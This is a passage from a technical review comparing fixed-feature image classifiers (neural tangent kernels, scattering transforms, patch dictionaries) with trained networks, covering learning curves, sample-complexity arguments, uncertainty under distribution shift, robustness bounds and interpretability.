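Approximations that need less compute would be necessary at that size. Sketching, one candidate, uses random projections to compress the kernel's very long feature vectors into short ones with nearly the same inner products. Adlam and colleagues note that such methods are faster but often less accurate, so they chose exact computation.

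Newer kernel methods have passed 91.2% on CIFAR-10, but they learn their kernels from the labels. For kernels that stay fixed during training, 91.2% still appears to be the highest published accuracy. In a deep kernel machine, training adjusts a matrix of similarities between images at every layer, much as it adjusts the filters in a network. *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (2023) reports 92.7%, and it too leaves ImageNet to future work. *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2024) raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy to 94.5%. Milsom and colleagues conclude that methods other than neural networks can do well on such tasks as long as they can learn representations from data.

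## How the gap to trained networks depends on the amount of data

Nearly all the accuracies so far are for classifiers trained on full training sets. Fixed features should be most competitive when labelled images are scarce, because the labels are needed only to fit the final weighted sum. With more labels, a trained network can improve its features as well as this sum.

### Small training sets

Shankar and colleagues compared kernels and networks on random, class-balanced subsets of CIFAR-10, using 20 subsets of each size. Their convolutional kernel was clearly more accurate than a 14-layer CNTK. A trained network with the same layout as their kernel did much worse than both kernels without batch normalisation, but was more accurate than both with it.

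They suspect that gradient descent had trouble finding good weights without batch normalisation, which they left out to match the kernel. If so, the kernels did better because the networks were poorly trained, and their lead is only weak evidence that kernels need fewer images.

The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, leaving 500 images per class. Without flipped copies, the kernel reaches 65.3% accuracy and the plain network 64.7%, but the network reaches 70.3% with batch normalisation.

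A compromise is to fix only the first layers. Oyallon and colleagues trained a residual network on top of a scattering transform, and these hybrids were slightly less accurate than fully trained networks on complete datasets. According to *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021), such hybrids gave state-of-the-art results when there were few labelled images. This would make sense if the first layers of a trained network mostly learn something like wavelets, since a small training set may not be enough to learn them.

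In the same paper, Gauthier, Thérien and colleagues use the labels to adjust the wavelets themselves. Training changes only a few parameters of the wavelet formula, and they report that this helps when labels are limited. The Morlet formula has three adjustable parameters, so adjusting all of them in 24 wavelets (three scales and eight angles) would mean learning 72 values. One mixing matrix in the networks by Zarka and colleagues has up to several million. The adjusted wavelets are no longer strictly fixed features, but each is still a wavelet with a known scale and direction.

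### Learning curves

A comparison at one training size can depend heavily on the training settings, as the batch normalisation example shows. Learning curves, which plot the test error against the number of training examples $n$, are more informative. They often follow a power law,

$$L(n)\approx\alpha\,n^{-\beta},$$

where a larger exponent $\beta$ means that the error falls faster. Halving the error takes $2^{1/\beta}$ times as many examples.

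Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured these exponents for a Myrtle network and two of its tangent kernels. One was the exact kernel for infinite width, and the other was the empirical kernel, computed from the gradients of the actual network at its random starting weights. The task was to distinguish dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of images produced by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. All three classifiers had the same optimiser settings.

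| Classifier | Exponent $\beta$ | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical tangent kernel, 64 channels in the first layer | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Exact tangent kernel, infinite width | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Trained network, 64 channels in the first layer | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

The difference in exponents is fairly robust to changes in the network's width and training. Vyas and colleagues tried widths of 16 and 1,024 channels, raised and lowered the learning rate, removed momentum, used the whole training set for every gradient step and trained without early stopping. The network's exponent ranged from 0.262 to 0.333, while the exact kernel's never exceeded 0.219.

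Even so, such a difference becomes obvious only with a lot of data. If a network and its kernel have the same error at some training size, the ratio of the kernel's error to the network's grows only as $n^{0.307-0.213}=n^{0.094}$. The training set must therefore be about 1,600 times as large before the network's error is half the kernel's.

In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) compared a wide residual network with its tangent kernel on CIFAR-10. Their learning curves were similar up to about 10,000 training images, and beyond that the network performed better. This threshold is an approximate reading of one pair of curves and could well differ for another network or training recipe. Still, it helps explain the history of these kernels, since CIFAR-10 has only five times that many training images.

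Göring and colleagues call the kernel's error minus the network's error, at a training size $m$, the feature-learning gap:

$$\Delta(m)=\mathcal E_{\text{kernel}}(m)-\mathcal E_{\text{network}}(m).$$

The gap is the test error of the fixed-feature classifier minus that of the trained network, so it is positive when the network does better. It measures how much training the features has helped, but can't be used to work out how training helped.

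Adlam and colleagues measured learning curves for kernels on much larger training sets, up to five million images from CIFAR-5m. The curves are relatively flat between 10 and 100 images, then follow steeper power laws over four to five orders of magnitude. More elaborate kernels have larger exponents, so their advantage grows with the data. On Tiny ImageNet, the exponent was also larger for images with higher resolution. These are the accuracies at the largest training sizes:

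| Classifier | Training images | CIFAR-5m | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected kernel | 2 million | 78.6% | 69.9% | 54.1% |
| Convolutional kernel without pooling | 5 million | 86.5% | 83.4% | 71.9% |
| Ten-layer Myrtle kernel | 1.6 million | 89.5% | 89.1% | 79.1% |
| ResNet-18 (trained network) | from CIFAR-5m | 89.4% | 89.0% | – |

The Myrtle kernel matches ResNet-18 here, but the two have different designs, and the table has no Myrtle network trained on the same images. On ordinary CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, the Myrtle network reaches 96.0%, far above this ResNet-18. The match need not contradict Vyas and colleagues, because a kernel with a good design can evidently match a network with a different design even if each network pulls ahead of its own kernel as the data grows.

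Artificial images also do not fully replace real photographs. The Myrtle kernel reached 89.1% on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on 1.6 million artificial images, while Shankar and colleagues' version reached 89.8% with the 50,000 real photographs and their mirror images. The exponents are smaller on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 test sets than on held-out CIFAR-5m images, so results on CIFAR-5m probably overstate how much a kernel would improve at classifying photographs if it were trained on more artificial images.

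Altered copies of real images also have limits as training data. Adlam and colleagues trained kernels on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-10, then on augmented versions of the whole set. For two of the three kernels, the slope of the learning curve changed visibly at the point where the original images ran out.

### Directions chosen before the labels

The usual theoretical explanation begins by splitting a kernel into simpler functions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, review this theory. Under mild conditions, a kernel can be written as

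$$K(x,x')=\sum_{j}\lambda_j\,\psi_j(x)\,\psi_j(x'),$$

where the functions $\psi_j$ are uncorrelated over the input distribution and the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ decrease. Each $\psi_j$ is a direction in the space of possible classifiers. Kernel regression learns directions with large eigenvalues first, and it needs more examples for the others. The kernel and the distribution of images determine both the directions and their order, so the labels have no influence on either.

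A kernel therefore works well if the correct classifier consists mostly of directions near the top of the list. As a rough rule, $n$ examples without label noise let a kernel learn its first $n$ directions. If the squared weight of direction $j$ in the correct classifier falls as $j^{-1-q}$, the part that remains unlearned is about

$$\sum_{j>n}j^{-1-q}\approx\frac{n^{-q}}{q},$$

which is a power law in $n$. A kernel whose directions suit the task better has a larger $q$, and hence a steeper learning curve.

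A trained network can use the labels to change its features. To test this, Vyas and colleagues trained networks on between 1,000 and 1,024,000 images and computed a tangent kernel from the gradients of each trained network. They then fitted each kernel to just 500 images. The more images a network had been trained on, the better its kernel performed, so the additional labels must have improved the features.

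However, training the features once on a limited sample isn't enough to match the network's learning curve. Vyas and colleagues took the kernel from a network trained on a fixed number of images and fitted it to increasing amounts of data. The exponent of the kernel's learning curve remained smaller than the network's.

### A target that depends on four unknown coordinates

In some simplified settings, one can prove that every fixed kernel needs far more examples than a trained network. Suppose an input $x$ consists of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, and the target depends on only four of them. Call the set of their positions $S$ and let

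$$f_S(x)=\frac14\sum_{i\in S}(x_i^2-1)+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\prod_{i\in S}x_i.$$

The learner knows at most the general form of this formula and has to find $S$ from examples. The target has variance 1, and the sum and the product each contribute half of it.

A kernel predictor has the form $\sum_i\alpha_iK(x_i,x)$. With $n$ training examples, it is a linear combination of $n$ functions, which depend on the inputs $x_i$ but not on the labels. These functions span a space $V$ of at most $n$ dimensions, and the labels determine only which function in $V$ the predictor is.

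Now count how many different targets $V$ can accommodate. There are $M=\binom d4$ possible sets $S$, and the products $g_S=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$ for different sets are uncorrelated and have variance 1. To be generous to the kernel, add the $d$ functions $x_i^2-1$ to $V$, so that it can represent the first half of every target exactly. The enlarged space has at most $n+d$ dimensions. Bessel's inequality limits how much of the products it can contain. If $P$ is the projection onto the enlarged space, then

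$$\sum_S\|Pg_S\|^2\le n+d.$$

Whatever part of $g_S$ lies outside the space remains as error. Since the product has a factor $1/\sqrt2$ in the target, the squared error averaged over all sets $S$ is at least

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{n+d}{M}\right).$$

With $d=100$, there are 3,921,225 possible sets, and reducing the average error below one quarter takes almost two million examples. With $d=1{,}000$, it takes about 21 billion, because the number of sets grows roughly as $d^4/24$.

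The argument applies to every kernel that doesn't depend on the labels, including kernels that use patches or whitening estimated from the training inputs. It also applies to a linear classifier on $D$ fixed features, with $D$ in place of $n$, so more examples cannot help if there are too few features.

A trained network can find $S$ much sooner. Consider a hidden neuron $\max(0,w\cdot x)$, where $w$ has length 1 and a random direction, in a network whose output starts near zero. The first gradient step moves $w$ along the average of $f_S(x)\,x$ over inputs with $w\cdot x>0$, up to a constant factor. For the quadratic half of the target, this average is

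$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(w_S-\tfrac12\|w_S\|^2\,w\right),$$

where $w_S$ keeps the four entries of $w$ in $S$ and sets the rest to zero. With $d=100$, $w_S$ typically has length 0.2 and the second term in the brackets length 0.02. The product half adds very little. The step therefore points almost entirely into the four relevant coordinates.

The network is trained on only a sample, so this step includes random error. The useful part of the step has length about $1/\sqrt{2\pi d}$, and the random error has length about $\sqrt{d/(2n)}$ after averaging over $n$ examples. The two are equal at $n=\pi d^2$, or about 31,000 examples for $d=100$. Once the hidden neurons depend mainly on the right coordinates, the network only has to fit a polynomial in four variables.

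This calculation covers one gradient step and is not a complete proof. For a fixed target error, Göring and colleagues list the number of examples a trained network needs as being of order

$$d\,r^p+d^2r,$$

where $r$ is the number of relevant directions and $p$ the degree of the polynomial. They draw on several theoretical papers, among them one by Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi from 2022. For $r=p=4$, the formula gives 65,600 for $d=100$ and about 4.3 million for $d=1{,}000$. The true numbers include unknown constants, so only the growth is directly comparable. When $d$ increases tenfold, the kernel needs about 10,000 times as many examples and the network about 65 times as many. With 65,600 examples and $d=100$, every fixed kernel still misses at least 49% of the variance on average.

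Göring and colleagues also tested targets of this kind, using polynomials of degree 5 with 20 inputs and three relevant directions. After roughly 1,000 training examples, the network's error fell orders of magnitude below that of its tangent kernel.

The result for networks requires normally distributed inputs and a polynomial target. The matrix of the target's average second derivatives must have rank $r$, so every relevant direction must appear in the quadratic part. The rank condition matters because, if the target were the product alone, the useful part of the first gradient step would be so small that detecting it would take on the order of $d^4$ examples, no fewer than the kernel needs.

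Photographs don't closely resemble this setting. Their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, whereas the inputs in the theorem vary equally in every direction. The class of a photograph also doesn't depend on a few fixed combinations of pixels, since the object can appear in different places. According to Göring and colleagues, convolutional tangent kernels favour smooth functions and patterns that depend on nearby pixels, which suits natural images. This would explain why the kernels keep up with trained networks on CIFAR-10 until the training set is large. The theorem helps explain why a gap can arise, but it is weaker evidence for how large the gap should be on images.

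### How sharp is the distinction?

Theorists often call a network "lazy" if its kernel stays constant during training, and contrast this with feature learning. St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that this binary distinction "may be overly simplistic", because a layer can change as a whole even when each of its neurons barely changes. They also prove that the correlation between the last hidden layer's features for two inputs changes during training. They suggest using the tangent kernel in place of networks too large to train.

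St-Arnaud and colleagues are right that hidden layers can change in this regime, but the changes they describe don't let an infinitely wide lazy network find $S$ with fewer examples. If the tangent kernel stays constant, every prediction is a combination of the functions $K(x_i,x)$, however much the hidden layers move together. The argument about the four coordinates uses only this fact, so the limit on fixed kernels still applies.

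The experiments on width give a better reason to doubt a sharp division between ordinary networks and infinitely wide ones, which seem to lie at different points on a continuous scale. Vyas and colleagues kept the training set at 4,000 images and made the network wider. Its accuracy first improved, then declined towards that of the exact kernel. On a second task, deciding whether the digit in a photograph of a house number is odd or even, they trained on only 1,000 images. This let them use wider networks, and the decline was stronger. The networks in common use usually have far fewer channels per layer than training images, while the equivalence with the kernel requires far more.

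A large change in the kernel is also not necessarily useful. Göring and colleagues trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and another with randomly shuffled labels. The tangent kernel changed by similar amounts in both, although nothing learned from shuffled labels can help classify new images. In a fully connected network on an artificial task, the kernel did change more with correct labels, but rescaling the network's output removed this difference and hardly affected the test error. They conclude that common definitions of feature learning measure how much the features change, which is a poor guide to how much they improve.

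### Other hospitals and other countries

When a classifier or predictor has to work on images from a different source than its training images, recognising when it is likely to be wrong may matter more than being as accurate as possible. In *Bayesian Scattering*, Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues (2026) propose scattering features as a simple baseline for such cases. They argue that features that do not depend on the training images cannot overfit them.

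Their tasks are regression tasks, in which the output is a number instead of a class. They feed the scattering features to a Gaussian process, which gives both a prediction and an estimate of its uncertainty. The prediction is the same as in kernel ridge regression, with the constant $\lambda$ in the role of the noise variance. If $k$ is the list of similarities between a new image $x$ and the training images, the variance of the underlying value is

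$$K(x,x)-k^T(\mathbf K+\lambda I)^{-1}k.$$

The second term is large when $x$ resembles the training images, so the uncertainty is small for such images. In the two-pixel example from the first section, the new image had features (2, 1), a similarity to itself of 5 and similarities of 2 and 3 to the training images. Its variance is $5-3.6=1.4$, so its standard deviation is about 1.2. The score of −0.2 is small compared with this, so classifying the image as an edge was little better than a guess.

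Fichera and colleagues used three datasets in which the training and test images come from different places:

- In the skin task, the system estimates how many pixels of a 64×64 image belong to a lesion. The training images come from Austria and the test images from Australia.
- The histology task is to estimate how many pixels show cell nuclei in a tissue image, with training and test images from different institutions.
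- For the wealth task, the system predicts an index of household assets from satellite images of 23 African countries, and no country appears in both the training and test sets.

In the main comparison, they trained on 1,000 images per task. They also fitted Gaussian processes to the features of two kinds of pretrained network, ConvNeXt and DINOv2, and trained an ensemble of five small ConvNeXt networks directly on the task. A second comparison used all 6,592 to 11,797 training images and a faster approximation of the Gaussian process. The table gives the root mean squared errors, in pixels for histology and skin:

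| Method | Histology, 1,000 images | Histology, all | Wealth, 1,000 images | Wealth, all | Skin, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every image | 635 | 623 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 817 |
| Ensemble of trained networks | 475 | – | 0.63 | – | – |
| Scattering | 392 | 375 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 540 |
| ConvNeXt Atto (3.7 million parameters) | 490 | 451 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 515 |
| ConvNeXt Base (88 million) | 513 | 481 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 556 |
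| DINOv2 Base (88 million) | 447 | 392 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 687 |

Scattering is the most accurate on histology, although its lead over DINOv2 Base isn't statistically significant. On skin lesions, it is about as accurate as ConvNeXt and much more accurate than DINOv2. On the wealth task, it is the least accurate of the feature maps, both with 1,000 images and with the full training set. Counting the pixels of nuclei or lesions depends mostly on local texture and colour, which scattering describes well. Signs of wealth in a satellite image are probably more like the objects in ordinary photographs, where learned features have a clear advantage.

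The methods differ more in how well they estimate uncertainty. Fichera and colleagues measure this with the negative log-likelihood, which is high when errors are large compared with the stated uncertainty. On histology, it was 0.82 for scattering and 11.0 for the ensemble of trained networks. On the wealth task, it was 1.06 for scattering and 7.8 for the ensemble, so the ensemble's predictions were far too confident on both tasks.

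This advantage comes mainly from the Gaussian process. A Gaussian process on pretrained features also had low negative log-likelihoods, between 0.84 and 0.98 on these two tasks. When Fichera and colleagues trained an ensemble of small networks on the scattering features for the skin task, the negative log-likelihood was 18.6, compared with 1.34 for a Gaussian process on the same features. The ensemble was slightly more accurate, with an error of 512 pixels compared with 543, so its higher negative log-likelihood evidently reflects overconfidence, which fixed features alone don't prevent.

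(Fichera and colleagues write that all the methods with fixed or pretrained features beat the directly trained ensemble on every measure. Their own table contradicts this for prediction error. On histology, for example, the ensemble is more accurate than both ConvNeXt feature maps.)

Choosing the settings is difficult in practice. The main comparison reports the best-performing configuration of each method, including the kernel, the number of wavelet scales and whether the features are unaffected by rotation. On the skin task, the scattering results depend strongly on these settings, and the fit to the training images was a poor guide to choosing them. A hospital without labelled images from its own patients might therefore choose a worse configuration. The histology results hardly changed with the settings, so they are more dependable in this respect.

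## What can be proved and inspected in a fixed pipeline

Researchers can prove properties of a feature map with a known formula before fitting a classifier to it, and those properties hold for every image. The stability theorems for scattering are an example. Explaining why a classifier labelled a particular photograph "cat" also requires examining the fitted weights and that photograph's features.

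### How far an image can move before its label changes

Mallat's theorem that scattering is non-expansive leads to a guarantee for individual images. Let $c$ be the class with the highest score for an image $x$, and $k$ any other class. Adding a change $\delta$ to the image changes the lead of $c$ over $k$ by

$$(w_c-w_k)\cdot\big(\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\big),$$

where $w_c$ and $w_k$ are the two classes' rows of weights. The size of this inner product is at most the product of the two norms, and the features move by at most $\|\delta\|$. The label therefore stays the same as long as

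$$\|\delta\| < \min_{k\ne c}\frac{s_c-s_k}{\|w_c-w_k\|}.$$

Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 2 and "truck" by 3, and the corresponding weight differences have norms 4 and 10. Dividing each lead by its norm gives 0.5 and 0.3, so if all other classes have larger ratios, no change with a norm below 0.3 can alter the label. "Truck" sets this limit, although "dog" has the second-highest score.

A change with a norm of 0.3 is small when it is spread over a whole image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by $\varepsilon$, the norm of the change is $\varepsilon\sqrt{3072}\approx55\,\varepsilon$. The guarantee then covers changes of up to 0.0054 per value, or about 1.4 of the 255 brightness steps. For a 224×224 image, it covers only 0.2 of a step.

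Standardising the features weakens the guarantee further. Many pipelines divide each feature by its standard deviation over the training images so that weak features can influence the classifier. Second-order scattering features are typically much weaker than first-order ones. Cheng and colleagues note that in their Haar transform the amplitude usually falls exponentially with the number of absolute values taken. Dividing by a small standard deviation stretches distances, so the standardised map is no longer non-expansive.

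If two features have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.01, a weight difference of (2.4, 3.2) on the standardised features becomes (24, 320) on the original features. Its norm rises from 4 to 321, so with a lead of 2 the guaranteed radius is only 0.006, not the 0.5 suggested by the standardised weights. The logarithm that Oyallon and Mallat apply to their features has a similar effect, because its slope at $u$ is $1/u$.

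A Gaussian kernel on top of scattering reduces the guaranteed radius less. If two images have scattering features a distance $d$ apart, their squared distance in the kernel's feature space is $2-2e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is at most $d^2/\sigma^2$. The kernel therefore stretches distances by at most a factor of $1/\sigma$, and the guaranteed radius shrinks by at most the same factor.

Other fixed feature maps don't have such a bound. In the patch method, an arbitrarily small change to the input can replace one of the $Q$ closest dictionary patches with another, so the features can jump. The two-layer tangent kernel is continuous, but two unit vectors at a small angle $\varphi$ have a squared feature distance of about $2\varphi/\pi$. At an angle of 0.01, the features are 0.08 apart, eight times as far as the inputs. At 0.0001, they are 80 times as far apart as the inputs. A guarantee is still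 possible for this kernel, but its radius scales with the square of the lead.

### An adversarial example against scattering

Oyallon and colleagues tested scattering with a linear classifier against adversarial changes, small changes designed to cause an error. Their classifier had 17.4% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, well below the 26.1% that Zarka, Thiry and colleagues later reported. They chose a wrong class, computed the gradient that favours it, and moved the pixel values up or down by $\varepsilon$ according to the gradient's sign, looking for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that produced that class. In the example they show, $\varepsilon=0.15$ changes the label from "tiger cat" to "magnetic compass".

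This is consistent with the theorem. Changing each of the 150,528 values in the image by 0.15 gives a change with a norm of about 58, so the features could also move by up to about 58 without contradicting the theorem. With the illustrative weights above, the guarantee would have covered changes of only up to 0.0008 per value. Oyallon and colleagues conclude that non-expansiveness is not enough to make a linear classifier robust to changes of this kind, and they suggest that a non-linear classifier designed to withstand particular kinds of noise might help.

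A single example can't show how often the attack works or how large $\varepsilon$ usually has to be. How visible the change is also depends on the scale of the pixel values. A change of 0.15 is 38 brightness steps if the values run from 0 to 1, but about 9 if they are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is common in ImageNet experiments.

### Accuracy on new images

Another guarantee limits how much worse a classifier does on new images than on its training images. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, built a convolutional network that initially computes the scattering transform exactly, then trained its filters. They prove that if the weights stay within a distance $R$ of their starting values, the error on new images exceeds a stricter form of the training error by at most an amount roughly proportional to $R/\sqrt M$,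 where $M$ is the number of training images. The stricter training error also counts images that the network classifies correctly by only a small margin.

The bound is loose at realistic sizes. Even for $R=0$, the extra term is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(6M/\delta)}{M-1}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. On DTD, a set of texture photographs in 47 classes, there were 3,008 training images. With $\delta=5\%$ the term is already 26 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues present the bound as a guide to designing networks and don't use it as a numerical guarantee.

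Their measurements on DTD say more about fixed features:

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Training accuracy minus test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering, linear classifier | 35.4% | 13.9 points |
| Same network, filters trained from wavelets | 43.3% | 48.0 points |
| Same network, filters trained from random values | 34.1% | 65.2 points |

Fixed scattering loses the least accuracy on new images, 14 points, but it classifies only about 49% of its training images correctly. Overfitting explains only that drop, so most of the errors must come from features that a linear classifier cannot separate.

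Because the starting point was known, Zhang and colleagues could also inspect what training had done. They compared each trained filter with the most similar Morlet wavelet. Filters that started as wavelets ended much closer to Morlet wavelets than filters that started from random values, even when both had moved equally far.

### Reconstructing a photograph from its features

One way to find out what a feature map discards is to look for another image with the same features. Oyallon and colleagues started from faint noise and changed its pixels by gradient descent to minimise $\|S_Jx-S_Jy\|$, where $x$ is the original photograph and $y$ the reconstruction. After 200 steps the distance stopped falling. They repeated this for several window sizes on a 256×256 image. The table adds the number of scattering coefficients per pixel value, calculated for eight angles:

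| Window | Coefficients per pixel value | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels ($J=2$) | 5.1 | Good |
| 8 pixels ($J=3$) | 3.4 | Good |
| 16 pixels ($J=4$) | 1.6 | Good |
| 32 pixels ($J=5$) | 0.67 | Several corners and borders wrong |
| 64 pixels ($J=6$) | 0.25 | Several corners and borders wrong |
| 128 pixels ($J=7$) | 0.09 | Only some textures recognisable |

The reconstructions get worse at the point where the transform produces fewer numbers than the image contains. At windows of 32 and 64 pixels, the reconstruction looks different from the photograph but has almost the same coefficients, so the features have lost the missing details. These details appear blurred or in the wrong place, as expected from averaging over a wide window. At 128 pixels the evidence is weaker because the coefficients match less closely. Gradient descent may have failed to find a better image, since no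 theorem guarantees that it finds the original.

The scattering classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet use windows of 8 and 16 pixels, sizes at which reconstruction works, so lost information is unlikely to be the main reason for the low accuracy on ImageNet. The features seem to contain most of what is visible in the photograph, but in a form that a weighted sum can't use. The hybrid networks support this, since a trained network on top of scattering is almost as accurate as one that receives the pixels.

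Oyallon and colleagues also used the reconstruction to generate new images. They trained a network to produce scattering coefficients for 32×32 images and then converted these into pixels. One difficulty is that each image has 15,552 coefficients but only 3,072 pixel values, so most lists of 15,552 numbers aren't the coefficients of any image.

### Textures with the same statistics

Texture synthesis aims to create a new image that looks like the same material as the original without copying it pixel by pixel. Bruna and Mallat (2018), in *Multiscale Sparse Microcanonical Models*, averaged each scattering coefficient over a whole image, then adjusted an image of noise until its averages matched. They compared this with matching simpler statistics, either the mean square or mean absolute value of each wavelet's output. Matching the mean squares worked for a nearly Gaussian texture but destroyed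 the geometry of the others. The textures made with scattering coefficients were much closer to the originals.

The tests also included random images whose distribution is known, because photographs of textures can only be judged by eye. One example was the Ising model from physics, a grid of values +1 and −1 in which neighbours tend to agree. Near the temperature at which large clusters form, the squared error in the model's energy was 0.07 with mean squares, 0.05 with mean absolute values and 0.009 with 116 scattering averages.

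Another test shows what the second-order coefficients add. Bruna and Mallat placed copies of a five-pixel pattern at random points that tended to line up horizontally. Matching the mean absolute values of wavelet outputs reproduced isolated spots but not the rows. Adding second-order coefficients and using scales of up to 64 pixels restored the rows, although the method matched only 580 numbers for an image of 65,536 pixels.

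Averaging over the whole image discards the position of each pattern, so a classifier that uses these averages cannot distinguish the original texture from the synthetic one. Discarding position is useful for recognising materials and helps explain the error of only 0.2% on the CUReT textures. It would be a serious drawback for photographs of objects, where the arrangement of the parts matters.

Scattering averages also lose some structure within textures. In sound, they don't reproduce the aligned harmonics of speech and music. Statistics from VGG, a trained network, give better-looking textures, but according to *Multiscale Sparse Microcanonical Models*, they use over 100 times as many parameters, more than the number of pixels in the image. In *Generalized Rectifier Wavelet Covariance Models For Texture Synthesis* (2022), Brochard, Zhang and Mallat kept the wavelets but used covariances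 of rectified outputs. They report much better results than Portilla and Simoncelli's older wavelet model on textures with complex geometry.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the scattering synthesis with colour images and took the results as evidence that the coefficients keep what matters about a texture. However, they also matched the correlations between the colours and then adjusted the brightness distribution of each channel, and these steps account for part of the resemblance to the original textures.

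### What a single coefficient responds to

*Visualizing and Improving Scattering Networks* (2017) examines coefficients one at a time, whereas reconstruction tests all the features together. It sets every coefficient but one to zero and runs an approximate inverse of the transform, which produces the pattern that the remaining coefficient represents. First-order coefficients give striped patches like the first-layer filters of AlexNet. Second-order coefficients give similar stripes when both wavelets have the same direction, and something closer to a checkerboard when the directions are far apart, such as 15 and 105 degrees.

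Such pictures give only a rough idea of the second layer. Bruna and Mallat show two images that only the second-order coefficients distinguish, because the wavelet outputs of one are concentrated in fewer places. No single pattern can show this difference, because it is a property of the whole image. *Analysis of time-frequency scattering transforms* (2016) compares the second-order coefficients of two fixed transforms on the same photograph. One mostly picked up the texture of a feather, and the other hair and round shapes. According to the paper, it is hard to describe precisely what these terms capture, even though their formulas are known.

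### The dimension of a patch dictionary

A dictionary of image patches is easier to inspect, because each filter is a small picture. But a CIFAR-10 dictionary can contain 60,000 patches, and the code marks 24,000 of them as close at every position. Thiry and colleagues therefore studied the dictionary as a whole to find out why comparing distances works, even though nearly all points in a high-dimensional space are about equally far apart.

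In CIFAR-10 patches, the standard deviation is about 1,000 times as large in the direction where the patches vary most as in the direction where they vary least. In ImageNet patches the ratio is about 100, probably because the photographs are more diverse. Before whitening, a small share of the directions holds 95% of the variance. Whitening evens out the variances, so more directions are needed to reach 95%, but the patches could still lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions.

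To test this, they used an estimate based on distances to neighbours. If points fill a surface of dimension $m$ evenly, the number within a radius $r$ grows as $r^m$, so the distance $\tau_k$ to the $k$-th nearest neighbour grows as $k^{1/m}$. In two dimensions, the 100th neighbour is twice as far away as the 25th. In 108 dimensions, it is only 1.3% further. The estimate $\hat m$ at a patch compares the distance to its $K$-th neighbour with the distances to all nearer ones:

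$$\frac{1}{\hat m}=\log\tau_K-\frac{\log\tau_1+\dots+\log\tau_{K-1}}{K-1}.$$

If $\tau_k$ is proportional to $k^{1/m}$, each difference $\log\tau_K-\log\tau_k$ equals $\frac1m\log(K/k)$. The average of $\log(K/k)$ is close to 1 for large $K$, so $\hat m$ is close to $m$.

With 16,000 patches and $K=4{,}000$, the estimated dimension of whitened patches was about a tenth of the number of values per patch, or about 11 for a 6×6 colour patch with 108 values. Thiry and colleagues call this strong evidence that image patches are low-dimensional. It would also explain why 12×12 patches, with 432 values each, still worked well on ImageNet.

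The gap is smaller than the figures of 11 and 108 suggest. The formula assumes that points fill a neighbourhood evenly, and a quarter of the dictionary is a large neighbourhood. For independent normal noise with 108 values, 16,000 points and the same $K$, the formula gives roughly 25 instead of 108. Patches still have a clearly lower dimension than noise, which fits with the eight points of accuracy lost when noise replaces them in the dictionary.

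These measurements describe patches in general. To explain one image's label, one has to look at the fitted classifier.

### One contribution per training image

The kernel formula $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_iK(x_i,x)$ splits every score exactly into one contribution per training image. In the two-pixel example from the first section, the new image's score of −0.2 is the sum of $\tfrac45\cdot2=1.6$ from the flat training image and $-\tfrac35\cdot3=-1.8$ from the edge image. Both contributions are much larger than the score because they nearly cancel, which can also happen with 50,000 training images.

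A contribution is not the same as the effect of leaving the image out, because the other weights then change too. If one removes the flat image and fits the classifier again, the edge image's weight becomes −1/3 and the new score is −1. The score has fallen by 0.8, half of the flat image's contribution. Kernel ridge regression has an exact formula for this effect, so there is no need to refit the classifier. Let $G=\mathbf K+\lambda I$ and let $k$ be the list of similarities between $x$ and the training images. Without training image $j$, the score is

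$$f_{-j}(x)=f(x)-\alpha_j\,\frac{(G^{-1}k)_j}{(G^{-1})_{jj}}.$$

For the flat image this gives $-0.2-0.8\cdot0.6/0.6=-1$, as before. The formula assumes that removing the image leaves the kernel unchanged. This is true of a data-independent kernel, but a kernel whose whitening or patches were computed partly from the removed image would change slightly.

Several groups have used such decompositions to explain trained networks. Yeh and colleagues, in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), treat a network's last layer as a linear classifier on learned features. If training has converged with a penalty on that layer's weights, each output splits into contributions $\alpha_i\,\mathbf f_i\cdot\mathbf f$, where $\mathbf f_i$ and $\mathbf f$ are the learned features of the training image and the new image. The usual alternative is an influence function, which estimates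 how the output would change if a training example had less weight. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that the two methods found wrong labels equally well, but the examples selected by the decomposition had more effect on the model's performance.

Fixed kernels should also help find wrong labels. The weight $\alpha_i$ is proportional to the remaining error on training image $i$, so it tends to be large when the image's label differs from those of similar images.

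For a trained network, the contributions assigned to training examples depend on the choice of kernel. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) shows that the last-layer method and influence functions correspond to different choices. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023), Engel, Wang and colleagues approximate a trained network with a kernel machine that uses the network's tangent kernel, and find that it is a good substitute. A fixed-kernel classifier doesn't need a substitute, because its own kernel produces the predictions.

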